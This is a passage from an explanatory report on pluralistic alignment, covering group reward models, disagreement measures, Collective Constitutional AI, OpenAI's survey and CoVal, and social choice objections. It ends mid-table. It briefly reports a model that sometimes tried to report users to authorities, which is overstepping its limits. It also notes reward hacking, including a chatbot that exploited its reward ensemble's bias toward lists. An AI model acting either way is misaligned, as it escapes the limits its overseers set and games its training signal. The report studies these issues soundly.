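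A developer could adapt these intervals to groups by counting two groups as opposed only if the interval for one group's margin lay entirely above zero and the other's entirely below. This would usually exclude margins of 0.1 and −0.1, which the simpler test for opposite preferences counts as a conflict.

### Tracking error and human disagreement separately

These intervals measure only estimation uncertainty, but other researchers have also tried to measure human disagreement. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, tested the two separately. They reversed a growing share of the training labels to imitate inconsistent annotators, and they gave the models unfamiliar material, such as legal questions and Japanese text, to create estimation uncertainty. The spread of a five-model ensemble tracked neither the simulated disagreement nor the estimation uncertainty.

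Sun and colleagues' own model predicts a range of scores for each answer. Its uncertainty rose as more labels were reversed, up to half of them, and then fell. It was also higher on unfamiliar material. But the model gives only one figure for uncertainty, so a high value could mean that annotators disagree or that the question is unfamiliar.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) measures the spread of an ensemble and the variance among annotators separately. The method discounts the reward when either is high, so it still treats a dispute among annotators as a defect. Singha tested it on simulated grid worlds and robot-control tasks with artificial annotators, so the results may not apply to reward models for text.

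The best way to estimate human disagreement is to train on records of it. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), such estimates correlated with annotators' actual disagreement at 0.785 when the model had learned from those records, and at 0.356 with a simple substitute. The separate estimate of model uncertainty was about equally good either way, which suggests the two estimates are largely independent. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) applies the same idea to reward models by using comparisons that several people have judged.

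Without these records, a model's uncertainty is a poor guide to human disagreement. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) found correlations of only 0.24 to 0.55 between them in two image datasets with several human labels per image.

### Several models for each group

The remedy is to train several models for each group, and then check whether the differences between groups exceed the differences between training runs. Let p_gk be the probability of preferring A that run k of group g's model predicts. Let p_g be the average over that group's runs, and p the average over all groups. With equal groups and the same number of runs in each, the earlier identity gains a third part:

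p(1 − p) = average of p_gk(1 − p_gk) + average variance between a group's runs + variance of p_g

The first term is the disagreement the models predict within groups, the second is the difference between training runs, and the third is the difference between the groups' averages.

The variance of p_g still contains some noise, because an average of a few runs is not exact. Let s² be the average sample variance between runs of the same group. With K runs, training chance gives each group's average a variance of s²/K. Among G groups with identical preferences, this alone would produce an expected variance of (G − 1)/G × s²/K between the averages. Subtracting it gives

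corrected group difference = variance of p_g − (G − 1)/G × s²/K

and any result below zero counts as zero.

Suppose a user asks whether the city should make parking free on Sundays. A developer has two groups and trains four models for each, which predict these probabilities of preferring answer A:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
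| Second group | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

With only the first run, the developer would see 0.72 for one group and 0.33 for the other. The groups appear to prefer opposite answers, and the variance between them is 0.038, almost double the example threshold of 0.02. In the second run, these apparent preferences reverse.

Over all four runs, the variance between the two averages is only 0.0012. The sample variance between runs is 0.016 in each group, so random variation in training alone should produce 1/2 × 0.016/4 = 0.002. This exceeds the observed variance, so the corrected group difference is zero. In the streets example, most of the variance would remain after the same correction. If each of its three probabilities were the average of four equally noisy runs, chance would account for only about 0.003 of the variance of 0.058.

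A corrected difference of zero does not prove that the groups agree. In the parking example, the gap of 7 percentage points has a standard error of about 9 points, so a real gap of 20 points is still possible. More runs would narrow the range.

Varying only the random seed also leaves out an important source of error, the sampling of participants. If a survey of a few dozen Chileans happens to include many keen cyclists, every run will learn from the same cyclists. The developer should therefore resample people, keeping each person's choices together, so that the spread includes this sampling error. They must subtract this part of the variance in full, without dividing by K, because averaging more resamples does not add people. Resampling cannot correct recruitment bias, such as PRISM's restriction to English speakers.

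The developer can also shuffle the participants into random groups of the same sizes as the real ones, train a model on each group and measure how far the models diverge. If the models trained on the real groups diverge no more than these do, the developer has no evidence of a difference between populations.

The main obstacle is the amount of training required. Eisenstein and colleagues' design uses five pretrained models with five fine-tuning runs each, so covering seven countries would require 175 reward models. Sharing a frozen network is much faster. Banerjee and colleagues needed 51 hours to train their first model, but only 7 hours to train all ten final layers on top of it. However, models that share a network vary less, which makes the error look smaller than it is. No known study has used several reward models per population to separate these three sources of disagreement.

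### Different causes, different actions

More data should shrink a gap between the groups' reward models if it comes from estimation error, but not if it comes from a conflict of values. A developer can test for this by training each group's model on half the data and then on all of it. If the gap shrinks, it probably came from estimation error.

If a developer mistakes model error for a real dispute, the chatbot may present two sides of a question about clock repair that has one right answer. A developer who mistakes a dispute for error may make the chatbot avoid an answer that one group strongly prefers, or may pay for more comparisons that settle nothing. Gleave and Irving suggest that wasted comparisons of this kind explain why a common method of choosing training data failed in their study. The method selects the comparisons a model is least certain about, which include many where people's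 choices are themselves unpredictable.

*Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) applies the distinction to photographs of faces. The system defers when people would disagree about the expression, and rejects the image when it is unlike the training data. A single uncertainty score is high in both cases, so no threshold on it can separate them. Using two scores helps, but they overlap. The score meant for human disagreement correlated with that disagreement at 0.657, and the score meant for unfamiliar images also correlated with it, at 0.586.

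If group reward models vary widely between runs, that is a reason to collect more choices from the groups before changing the chatbot's behaviour. If each group's runs agree but the groups differ, a balanced answer or deferral is a reasonable option.

### What shared pretraining hides

Training more runs cannot reveal an error that all of them share, and shared pretraining is a likely source of such errors. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on the same preference data but started some from Llama and others from Gemma, two families of open language models. The Llama versions gave relatively higher scores to words about individual goals, such as "success", and the Gemma versions to words about relationships. They also describe an earlier comparison of two models, one from each family, that one developer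 had trained on the same data. Among one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma version scored forms of "Love" highest and the Llama version forms of "Freedom".

If a developer built the Chilean model on Llama and the Israeli model on Gemma, differences between Llama and Gemma could look cultural. The group models therefore all need the same starting model, but they then inherit its leanings. Repeating the comparison with a second starting model would show which group differences depend on the first.

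Varied pretraining does not remove every shared error. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chatbot against an ensemble whose members had different pretraining seeds. Lists made up about 8 per cent of the answers in the human preference data, and people preferred them no more often than they rejected them. After training, about half of the chatbot's answers were lists, because the ensemble's members tended to overrate that format. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains mathematically why comparing models would not expose this. Disagreement measures how far the models are from their average, and a shared error moves both the models and the average. Detecting a shared error requires outside evidence or further assumptions.

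Comparing groups helps here because an error that affects every group equally cancels out. Zerhoudi (2026), in *Wrong Together*, estimated how much cancels by asking six language models to predict how people in 12 countries had answered 60 survey questions. The models shared 58 per cent of the variance in error. About two-thirds of this was the same in every country, so it disappeared when Zerhoudi compared countries. The rest, 21 per cent of the original error variance, differed by country, so it remains in the comparison, and disagreement between models cannot reveal it because they all share it. A stereotype of one country that all the models had learned would produce this kind of error.

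Disagreement between the models was still a useful warning. Zerhoudi counted an estimate as invalid if it was clearly wrong by more than ten percentage points. For differences between two countries, an invalid estimate had more disagreement than a valid one 87 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for estimates about a single country. But when Zerhoudi set aside the 20 per cent of country differences with the most disagreement, the share of invalid estimates among those with a clear verdict fell only from 64 to 55 per cent.

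These models were prompted to answer as a person from each country and had not been trained on that country's choices. Group reward models are trained on such choices, so they may make fewer errors of this kind, although they start from similar language models. A developer can find out only by comparing their predictions with new choices from people in each country.

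## The case for settling contested matters in public rules

A developer who has to ask people in each country whether the group models are right could instead ask them how a chatbot should treat a contested question, and publish the answer as a rule. Supporters of public rules argue against settling such questions with a hidden score, which comes without reasons that people could dispute. Anyone can read a written rule, object to it and propose a better one. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, point out that preference data record people's decisions but not their reasons, which makes the data hard to audit.

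The missing reasons matter most when people want the same thing but predict different effects. Suppose one group likes the answer favouring car-free streets because it expects local shops to gain customers, and another dislikes it because it expects them to lose customers. The two groups' reward models would diverge widely, although both groups want busy shops and evidence could settle the dispute. *Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya et al., 2024) calls this mixing of wishes and predictions "normative-empirical conflation" and argues that people should state their aims directly, so that a false prediction does not hide an agreement.

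Supporters also appeal to fair procedure. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) draws on the philosopher Iason Gabriel's argument that people who disagree about principles may still accept the outcome of a process that gives nobody an arbitrary advantage. People whose choices train a reward model don't take part in such a process, because nobody asks them how the chatbot should treat later questions.

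Developers can train a chatbot on written rules with Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The constitution is a list of principles in ordinary language. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes two phases. In the first, a model answers harmful requests, a copy of it criticises each answer against a randomly chosen principle, and the original model revises the answer. Developers then train a new model on the revisions. In the second phase, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a random principle, and these picks replace human choices in reinforcement learning. The chatbot is therefore still trained with a learned score, but the score is based on judgments about how well answers fit principles that people can read.

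Anthropic publishes its current constitution for Claude in full and lets anyone reuse it, but the company and its contributors wrote it. A collective constitution instead draws its principles from the input of many members of the public.

### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public participation in technology, trained what Huang and colleagues believe was the first language model to follow principles from the public. They recruited 1,002 American adults through a survey company, aiming for a representative sample by age, gender, income and geography, but the company's tools did not let them include race. They admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because unscreened pilot participants had submitted confused or irrelevant statements. The sample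 therefore represents Americans who already knew something about generative AI.

Participants used Polis, an open-source platform where people vote "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure" on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 opening statements, some deliberately controversial. Participants had to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before adding one. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, an average of 34 each.

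Moderators then cut the list to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and anything they considered irrelevant. They rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anyone. Two years later the question had become practical. He and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a newer model, Claude Opus 4, sometimes tried to report users to the authorities for serious wrongdoing. The public might have had a view on such reporting, but the moderators had removed the statement.

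### Opinion groups and the consensus measure

Polis groups participants by their votes, without using age, party or any other label. It places them on a two-dimensional map, with people who vote alike close together, and then divides the map into clusters. Here it found two groups, with 708 and 386 members. These add up to more than 1,002 because, as Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* explains, the published group chart uses data from before the researchers removed invalid participants.

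Huang and colleagues ranked statements by "group-aware consensus". If P_1 to P_G are the estimated shares of each of G groups that agree with a statement, the measure is their product:

Consensus = P_1 × P_2 × … × P_G

Suppose 95 per cent of the larger group (708 participants) and 40 per cent of the smaller one (386) agree with a statement. About 76 per cent of all participants then agree, but the consensus score is only 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. A statement with 90 per cent support in each group scores 0.81.

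The 275 statements scored 0.64 on average, with a range of 0.04 to 0.96. To set a cut-off, the researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in the constitution Anthropic had written for Claude, then took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas. The lowest score among those selected was 0.723. Because no share can exceed 1, a statement needed agreement from at least 72.3 per cent of each group, or about 85 per cent of each if support was equal.

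The number of groups affects the score. A third group with 85 per cent support would lower such a statement's score from 0.72 to 0.61. Because Huang and colleagues aimed for a fixed number of ideas, their cut-off would have fallen too, but the order of the statements could have changed.

Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, examined how Polis formed its groups in 119 conversations. The software always forms two to five groups, so it divides participants even if they barely disagree. Of 114 conversations with a reported number, 85 had two groups. Each calculation also starts from the previous result, so the outcome depends on the order in which votes arrived. When Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes alone, it matched the reported number in 70 of 112 conversations. Gelauff does not claim that the new numbers are better, but a finding that "the public has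 two camps" depends partly on the software, just as divergence between group reward models depends partly on the training method.

### What happened to divisive statements

The statement that the AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights failed, and so did the opposite statement, that it should put personal responsibility and liberty above collective welfare. Neither had enough support in both groups. Others, such as "AI should not give advice", failed because too few people agreed overall.

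Most statements were less divisive. Huang and colleagues measured polarisation as 1 minus the absolute difference between the share of votes that agree and the share that disagree, so an even split scores 1 and unanimity scores 0. The median was 0.25, the score of a statement with 85 per cent agreement, 10 per cent disagreement and 5 per cent passes. They conclude that participants broadly agreed on how a chatbot should behave.

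Polis may have contributed to this result. Across Gelauff's conversations, about 82 per cent of statements with at least ten votes from people other than their author drew more agreement than disagreement. From 2018 to early 2025, the software was also designed to favour popular statements in selecting what to show next. Other things being equal, a statement with ten votes in favour and none against had 121 times the weight of one with ten against and none in favour.

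The researchers merged similar statements, then reworded the resulting list so that each began "Choose the response that". This produced a public constitution of 75 principles. About half of its concepts also appear in Anthropic's constitution, but it puts more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. One principle is to choose the response that gives "balanced and objective information that reflects all sides of a situation", and another is to choose the one that "most acknowledges more than one correct answer".

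These two principles are the best evidence in the project for settling contested matters by public rule. Participants disagreed about whether liberty or collective welfare comes first, but large majorities in both groups agreed on how a chatbot should treat such disputes. Participants did not say which questions count as disputes, so a chatbot that follows the principles still needs a way to recognise disputes.

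### Training and results

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. They compared both with Claude Instant 1.2, an existing model whose Elo ratings they set to zero. Elo ratings are calculated from wins and losses in paired comparisons, which human raters judged in this case.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
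| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

Only the harmlessness ratings differ noticeably. A lead of 22 points corresponds to winning about 53 per cent of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call the difference barely statistically significant, while Anthropic reports no significant difference.

The clearest gain was on BBQ, a test of social bias that leaves out information needed to answer a question and checks whether the model fills the gap with a stereotype. The public model was less biased than the other model on all nine social dimensions, with an especially large improvement for disability, which fits the constitution's emphasis on access. It was less biased than Claude Instant 1.2 on six of those dimensions. Anthropic describes the gain as "clear but small".

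On political survey questions, the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less like those of Americans across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the model refusing more often, probably because the constitution calls for impartiality. A rule in favour of showing all sides therefore seems to have kept the model from showing any side on some political questions.

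The public model was more forthcoming about disputed matters that evidence can settle. Asked whether the Moon landings were fake, it answered no and explained why, while the other model replied that it had no view on "controversial claims". Asked whether to ban dogfights to the death, the public model answered yes and the other changed the subject. On climate change, the public model gave no judgment of its own but reported the scientific consensus. The researchers wrote these prompts to bring out differences, so the examples don't show how common they are.

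None of the tests directly measured whether the models followed their constitutions. Both models also trained on the same prompts, which Anthropic thinks was probably a mistake because some public principles may not apply to any of those prompts.

### OpenAI's survey of its own rules

OpenAI started from its Model Spec, an existing public document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants, who did not read the Spec, ranked four possible answers to each of up to 20 prompts on which the best behaviour is a matter of opinion, and explained their choices.

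OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Spec. On average, people agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 per cent figure measures support for the Spec imperfectly. Earlier training had exposed the ranking model to data about human preferences, which may partly explain why it agreed with people. OpenAI also says that the Spec leaves room for interpretation and that another model might rank the answers differently.

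Staff and a reasoning model turned the gaps into proposed changes. OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. Its reviewers considered risks that no ranking of single answers can reveal, such as whether a permissive rule would allow large-scale political manipulation. This is an advantage of rules over scores for each query, because people writing a rule can consider its effects across millions of conversations. But OpenAI made the final decisions and did not ask participants whether the proposals matched what they meant.

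The study used preferences that participants had in common. OpenAI acknowledges that disagreements among participants show "cultural divides where no single default will satisfy everyone", and leaves these to later research.

### CoVal

The survey also collected people's reasons. For each prompt, participants rated six criteria for a good answer from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) used language models to remove unusable entries and published the rest in *CoVal* as rubrics, or lists of criteria. The dataset has 986 prompts and about 15,000 rubric items.

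CoVal-full keeps criteria that contradict each other. CoVal-core has at most four criteria per prompt, chosen for high average ratings and compatibility with each other. Language models did most of the merging and selecting, with human review.

One prompt is about whether a universal basic income would help the American economy. In the full version, several criteria call for arguments on both sides, and one calls for a clear, one-sided stance, but its average rating was negative. The core version calls for evidence from real trials, thorough pros and cons, a discussion of work incentives, and no suggestion that poorer people are lazy. Participants in effect specified a balanced answer, in more detail than a divergence score could provide.

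In another prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. The full rubric includes two conflicting criteria, one that the chatbot should state a clear moral objection and another that it should keep a neutral tone and not scold. Both had positive average ratings, but neither is in the core rubric. The four core criteria are that the chatbot should warn about the legal risks, challenge the stereotype, mention the business advantages of women leaders and not encourage men-only job advertisements. A chatbot could satisfy all four with or without condemning the manager, so the core rubric doesn't settle whether it should.

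Hitzig and colleagues also turn the full rubrics into scores. Each criterion that an answer meets adds its mean rating, multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If 16 people give a criterion an average of 5, it adds 10 points before the final scaling. But if eight people rate it 8 and eight rate it −8, the mean is zero and it adds nothing, like a criterion that nobody cares about. The published ratings show the split, but the score loses it, as a pooled reward model does.

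To test the scores, the researchers had 982 people, including 297 newcomers from 31 countries, rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. People preferred the higher-scoring answer in a little over 60 per cent of individual comparisons. The full scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on 75 per cent of pairs, and the core scores on 76 per cent. Predictions were more reliable when the gap between scores was larger. The result shows that people's criteria carry over to new answers and new raters, but all 140 prompts already had rubrics, so it doesn't show whether the criteria carry over to new questions.

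### Written rules compared with group scores

| | Group reward models | Collective Constitutional AI | CoVal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | Keep differences between groups, lose those within them | Published votes show it, the constitution leaves it out | Full version keeps conflicting criteria, core version drops them |
| What outsiders can inspect | At most, each group's scores | Statements, votes and final principles | Criteria and ratings for each prompt |
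| A new query | The models score any answer | A model has to interpret general principles | Needs a new rubric |

The clearest advantage of group reward models is that they can score new queries without a new survey. A general principle also covers new queries, but someone or something has to decide what it requires.

Clifford and colleagues used the same lists of principles to choose between answers in two ways, by having a language model judge and by taking a simple majority vote of the principles that applied. The two methods chose the same answer only 73 per cent of the time. Agreement rose to 78 per cent after the researchers filtered and reworded the principles. Different language models also differed on which answer a given principle favoured. Language models had inferred these principles from preference data, so the figures may not hold for principles that people wrote. Still, the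 public cannot tell from a published list of principles how a chatbot will weigh them. Huang and colleagues say the same of their constitution, which left trade-offs between principles to the model.

Courts have long had to apply rules to facts that the drafters did not foresee, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares a model with a judge in that position. The judge looks to earlier cases, and turns to wider values when those cases support more than one outcome. Each decision then helps clarify the rule. A developer could imitate this by publishing examples of decided cases alongside each principle.

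Some public principles are too vague for examples to clarify. He and colleagues single out "Choose the response that is most worthwhile" and a similar principle that uses "most acceptable", both of which passed the consensus test. They note that vague wording helps lawmakers agree because each side can read its own meaning into a statute. If that also happens on Polis, a consensus filter would favor statements that leave disagreements unresolved.

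Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, tested this idea on four Polis conversations, one about ride-hailing in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria. They counted a statement as ambiguous if simulated readers disagreed about which concrete cases it allowed. More ambiguous statements did not win significantly more support across the opinion groups. In separate data from the Habermas Machine, fewer people strongly agreed with more ambiguous statements, but about as many disagreed. The simulated readers are a weakness because, in a test on 20 university speech policies, their ambiguity scores correlated only moderately (0.48) with those from real people. The results are some evidence that consensus does not depend on vagueness, but vague principles can still win broad support.

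Vagueness also makes written rules harder to check than they look. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* and the legal proposals of He and colleagues both treat rules as needing further work after they are published. One of those proposals is to rewrite a rule when models interpret it differently.

### Does consensus favour the majority?

Critics object that a rule needing broad support will rarely suit a minority. Suppose there are two Polis groups, and a tenth of each strongly opposes a statement that everyone else agrees with. The statement's consensus score is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so it passes easily. A statement that only this minority supports scores 0.01. Polis's measure protects a minority only if its members vote alike on enough statements to form a group of their own.

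The constitution left out both sides of the dispute over liberty and welfare, but the chatbot still had to answer questions that involve the two values. In practice, its other principles and its earlier training determine those answers, and the developer controls much of both.

Hitzig and colleagues accept that CoVal-core often reflects the dominant views of their participants. In one prompt, a parent wants help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. Under the core rubric, the chatbot should keep a neutral tone but also affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many people would defend that second criterion, but a parent whose religion teaches otherwise would not regard it as neutral. The core rubric does not show whether any participants objected to it.

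Defenders reply that multiplying the groups' shares gives a smaller group much more power than a simple count would. In the earlier example, 76 per cent overall support was not enough because the smaller group was mostly opposed. Huang and colleagues also published the votes, so participants on the losing side can see that they lost. A minority inside a group reward model has neither protection, because its choices are averaged with the rest of the group's and nobody publishes a list of what it wanted.

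It can also help to ask people to choose rules for AI without knowing how the rules would affect them personally. He and colleagues describe an experiment in which this made participants more concerned about fairness and more willing to protect the worst-off.

Replies that set out several positions work better for large minorities than for small ones. A rule requiring such replies still serves a small minority better than a rule that favors one side, provided the chatbot includes that minority's position.

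### Letting divergence set the agenda

Public rules and group reward models could make up for each other's weaknesses. People would use the group models to find questions that the rules do not settle, and would then decide for themselves what to do about them. The models' mistakes would then matter less, because a false alarm would waste some of the public's time but would not change any answers.

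The developer would first get users' consent, remove personal details from a sample of real queries, and run the group models on it. Suppose the models disagree about car-free streets, parking charges and cycle lanes by more than training noise can explain. Staff would check whether an existing rule covers these queries, and ask people from each group whether the predicted preferences are right. If the disagreement is real and no rule applies, the developer would put the topic to the public.

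Participants should see actual prompts and answers, as in OpenAI's survey. Huang and colleagues regret not showing examples of model behaviour, which would have helped people connect abstract principles with results. The public might then approve a rule such as "On local transport policy, explain the main options and who gains or loses from each, and recommend one only if the user states a priority". The developer would publish the rule with the votes and some examples of how cases were decided, and train the chatbot to follow it. It would also need safeguards against organised attempts to manipulate the vote.

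No known study has tried this combination. OpenAI's survey resembles it most closely, since it used gaps between people's rankings and the Model Spec to propose changes to the spec. Group reward models would instead be used to find gaps between populations.

Konya and colleagues tested another division of labour, in which the public chose objectives and experts wrote the rules. About 300 Americans discussed how a chatbot should respond to mental-health queries, and GPT-4 drafted objectives from statements with support in every population group. Seven mental-health experts refined the drafts, and about 300 more people voted on them. An objective needed more than 75 per cent support overall and more than 66 per cent in the group that favoured it least. The final sets had 96 to 98 per cent support overall and at least 92 per cent in every group.

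The experts then wrote between 9 and 27 rules for each of three kinds of query, and a language model scored answers against them. On 65 test answers, these scores correlated at 0.84 with the experts' judgments of how well the answers served the public's objectives. Konya and colleagues suggest that people agree more easily on objectives than on policies because they can share an objective without making the same predictions about a policy's effects. Mental health is a favourable subject for this approach, since nearly everyone wants a person in crisis to be safe. The study looked for shared aims and left conflicting ones to future work, so it does not show that the public could agree on rules for the questions that group reward models would flag as contested.

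If no proposed rule gets enough support, the chatbot needs a default, such as the principle in favour of showing all sides. Developers must also decide what "enough support" means. Suppose one rule has 80 per cent support in each of two groups, and another has 99 per cent in one and 70 per cent in the other. Polis multiplies the group shares, which favours the second rule by 0.69 to 0.64. Konya and colleagues use the lowest group share, which favours the first by 0.80 to 0.70. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), which also ranked statements by their lowest group share, acknowledges that this captures only a narrow idea of consensus and that the right measure may depend on the situation.

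## Objections from social choice theory

Multiplying the groups' shares and taking the lowest share are both voting rules. Social choice theory is the study of how such rules combine people's preferences and whether they meet requirements that seem fair. Some of its main results show that no rule can meet certain combinations of these requirements.

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known of these results, which Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Arrow wanted a rule that turns any set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking. He required that the group prefer A to B whenever everyone does, and that the group's order of A and B depend only on how individuals order those two. With three or more options, only a dictatorship, in which one person's preferences always decide,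 meets these conditions.

Societies therefore use rules that break at least one requirement, and the choice of rule matters. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count, which here gives two points for a first place and one for a second, elects C with 25 points. Instant runoff removes C, which has the fewest first places, and then elects A by 12 votes to 11. A third rule, ranked pairs, elects B.

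Critics argue that using disagreement between group reward models to identify contested questions has the same difficulties as other ways of combining preferences. Each model already combines its group members' preferences by a voting rule, and the models' scores are not on a common scale. The disagreement also depends on how developers define the groups, and using it as a signal gives people a reason to misreport what they want.

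### Each group model is already a vote

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that standard reward training combines people's choices by Borda count. In this setting, an answer's Borda count is its average share of the choices when people compare it with the other answers:

Borda(a) = average over the other answers b of P(a over b)

The theorem is that the trained model scores answer *a* above answer *b* exactly when *a* has the higher Borda count. It assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs of answers and a model that can give each answer any score.

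In the simplest version of the proof, the training penalty is lowest when each answer's average predicted chance of winning equals its average share of the real choices. Raising an answer's score raises its predicted chance against every other answer, so the answers that win more often must have the higher scores. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a June 2026 survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues, traces the underlying equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

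Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. The company asks users which answers they find more helpful. Suppose 80 per cent of users come from high-income families and prefer answers that don't mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. An answer that mentions the grant then gets 20 per cent of the choices against one that doesn't, so its margin is −1.39. Training on these choices makes the chatbot leave the grant out, although poorer students may need it to afford college.

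Comparisons don't record how much each student benefits. Suppose reading about the grant takes 1 point of benefit from a high-income student and gives a low-income student 20. The average effect is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2 points, so the chatbot should mention the grant. If low-income students gained only 1 point, the average would be −0.6 and the chatbot should leave it out. The comparisons are the same in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average benefits from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They add that giving extreme preferences less weight is sometimes good, because catering to the people with the most extreme views could be dangerous.

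Group reward models would expose this problem if the company grouped students by family income, because the two models would rank the answers in opposite orders. If it grouped them by region instead, and every region had the same mix of incomes, each regional model would predict 0.20. The between-group variance would be zero, so the minority's preference would still go undetected.

### Copies, cycles and unanimous groups

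A Borda count also depends on which other answers people saw. Suppose 60 per cent of a group prefer A to B, so that A's Borda count is 0.60 and B's is 0.40. The developer then adds a reworded copy of B that everyone finds slightly worse. A still wins 60 per cent of the time against each version of B, so its count stays at 0.60. B wins 40 per cent of the time against A and 100 per cent against its copy, so its count rises to the average, 0.70. The group's model now scores B above A, although nobody's preferences have changed.

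In their survey, Halpern and colleagues describe clones, or near-copies of an answer, as a particular risk for chatbots, which tend to produce many paraphrases of the same answer. One remedy is to give less weight to answers that closely resemble many others, but developers must then decide how to measure similarity. With group reward models, two populations with identical preferences could appear to disagree because they rated different mixtures of answers. This could happen with the PRISM dataset, because participants wrote their own prompts and rated live replies.

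Another distortion arises when developers prepare the data. According to the survey, many replace several people's judgments of a pair of responses with the majority's choice before training. If 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another prefer response A, the true variance between the groups is 0.01. Using each group's majority choice changes these figures to 100 per cent and 0 per cent, which raises the variance to 0.25.

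Majority preferences can also form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example in which each majority is two-thirds. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, because if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, A must score higher than C. The three answers have equal Borda counts, so the best-fitting model scores them equally and predicts 0.50 for every pair.

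Suppose a second group has the same preferences in reverse. Its model also predicts 0.50 for every pair, so the two models agree. But the groups' actual shares on each pair are 0.67 and 0.33, a variance of 0.028, above the example threshold of 0.02.

Dong and colleagues prove that making a reward model's internal representation of the answers more detailed reduces the error from treating different answers as the same, but can expose more preference cycles that no score can fit. In experiments on synthetic data and three real preference datasets, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

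A group's reward model can score answer B above answer A even when every annotator in the group prefers A. This can happen because the scores for all answers come from the same network weights, so a change that improves the fit on many comparisons can worsen it on others. The survey describes a proof of this result for a simple reward model that adds up weighted features of an answer, and later work extended it to richer models. The proofs don't establish how often such failures happen.

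### Scores without a common scale

Doubling all of a group's scores leaves its order of preference unchanged. It can still change which question looks most contested. Suppose two groups' models score answers to two questions, one about banning private fireworks and one about charging tourists more at museums:

| | First group's margin | Second group's margin | Gap between margins | Variance of probabilities |
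|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 0.2 | −0.9 | 1.1 | 0.017 |
| Museums | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.011 |
| Fireworks, first group doubled | 0.4 | −0.9 | 1.3 | 0.024 |
| Museums, first group doubled | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.032 |

The fireworks question looks more contested than the museum question until the doubling, which reverses the order. This happens on both measures, so turning margins into probabilities does not remove the problem. With a threshold of 0.02, the chatbot would flag neither question before the doubling and both after it. The doubling again does not affect the simpler test for opposite preferences.

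The scale of a model's scores depends partly on training choices unrelated to the group. Siththaranjan and colleagues, for example, include an optional penalty that pulls scores towards zero. Calibrating each model's probabilities against its group's real choices corrects for this.

Even an accurate probability from a group reward model doesn't measure how much the group's members care. Comparing the strength of different people's preferences is an old problem in social choice, and more accurate reward models don't solve it.

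### Redrawing the groups

Suppose a user asks whether the city should cap rents, and answer A is in favour. The population consists of four subgroups of equal size. Renters in the north and renters in the south each prefer A with probability 0.9, and homeowners in the north and in the south each prefer it with probability 0.1. A developer can pair them by housing or by region:

| Groups | Probabilities for A | Total | Within groups | Between groups |
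|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renters and homeowners | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
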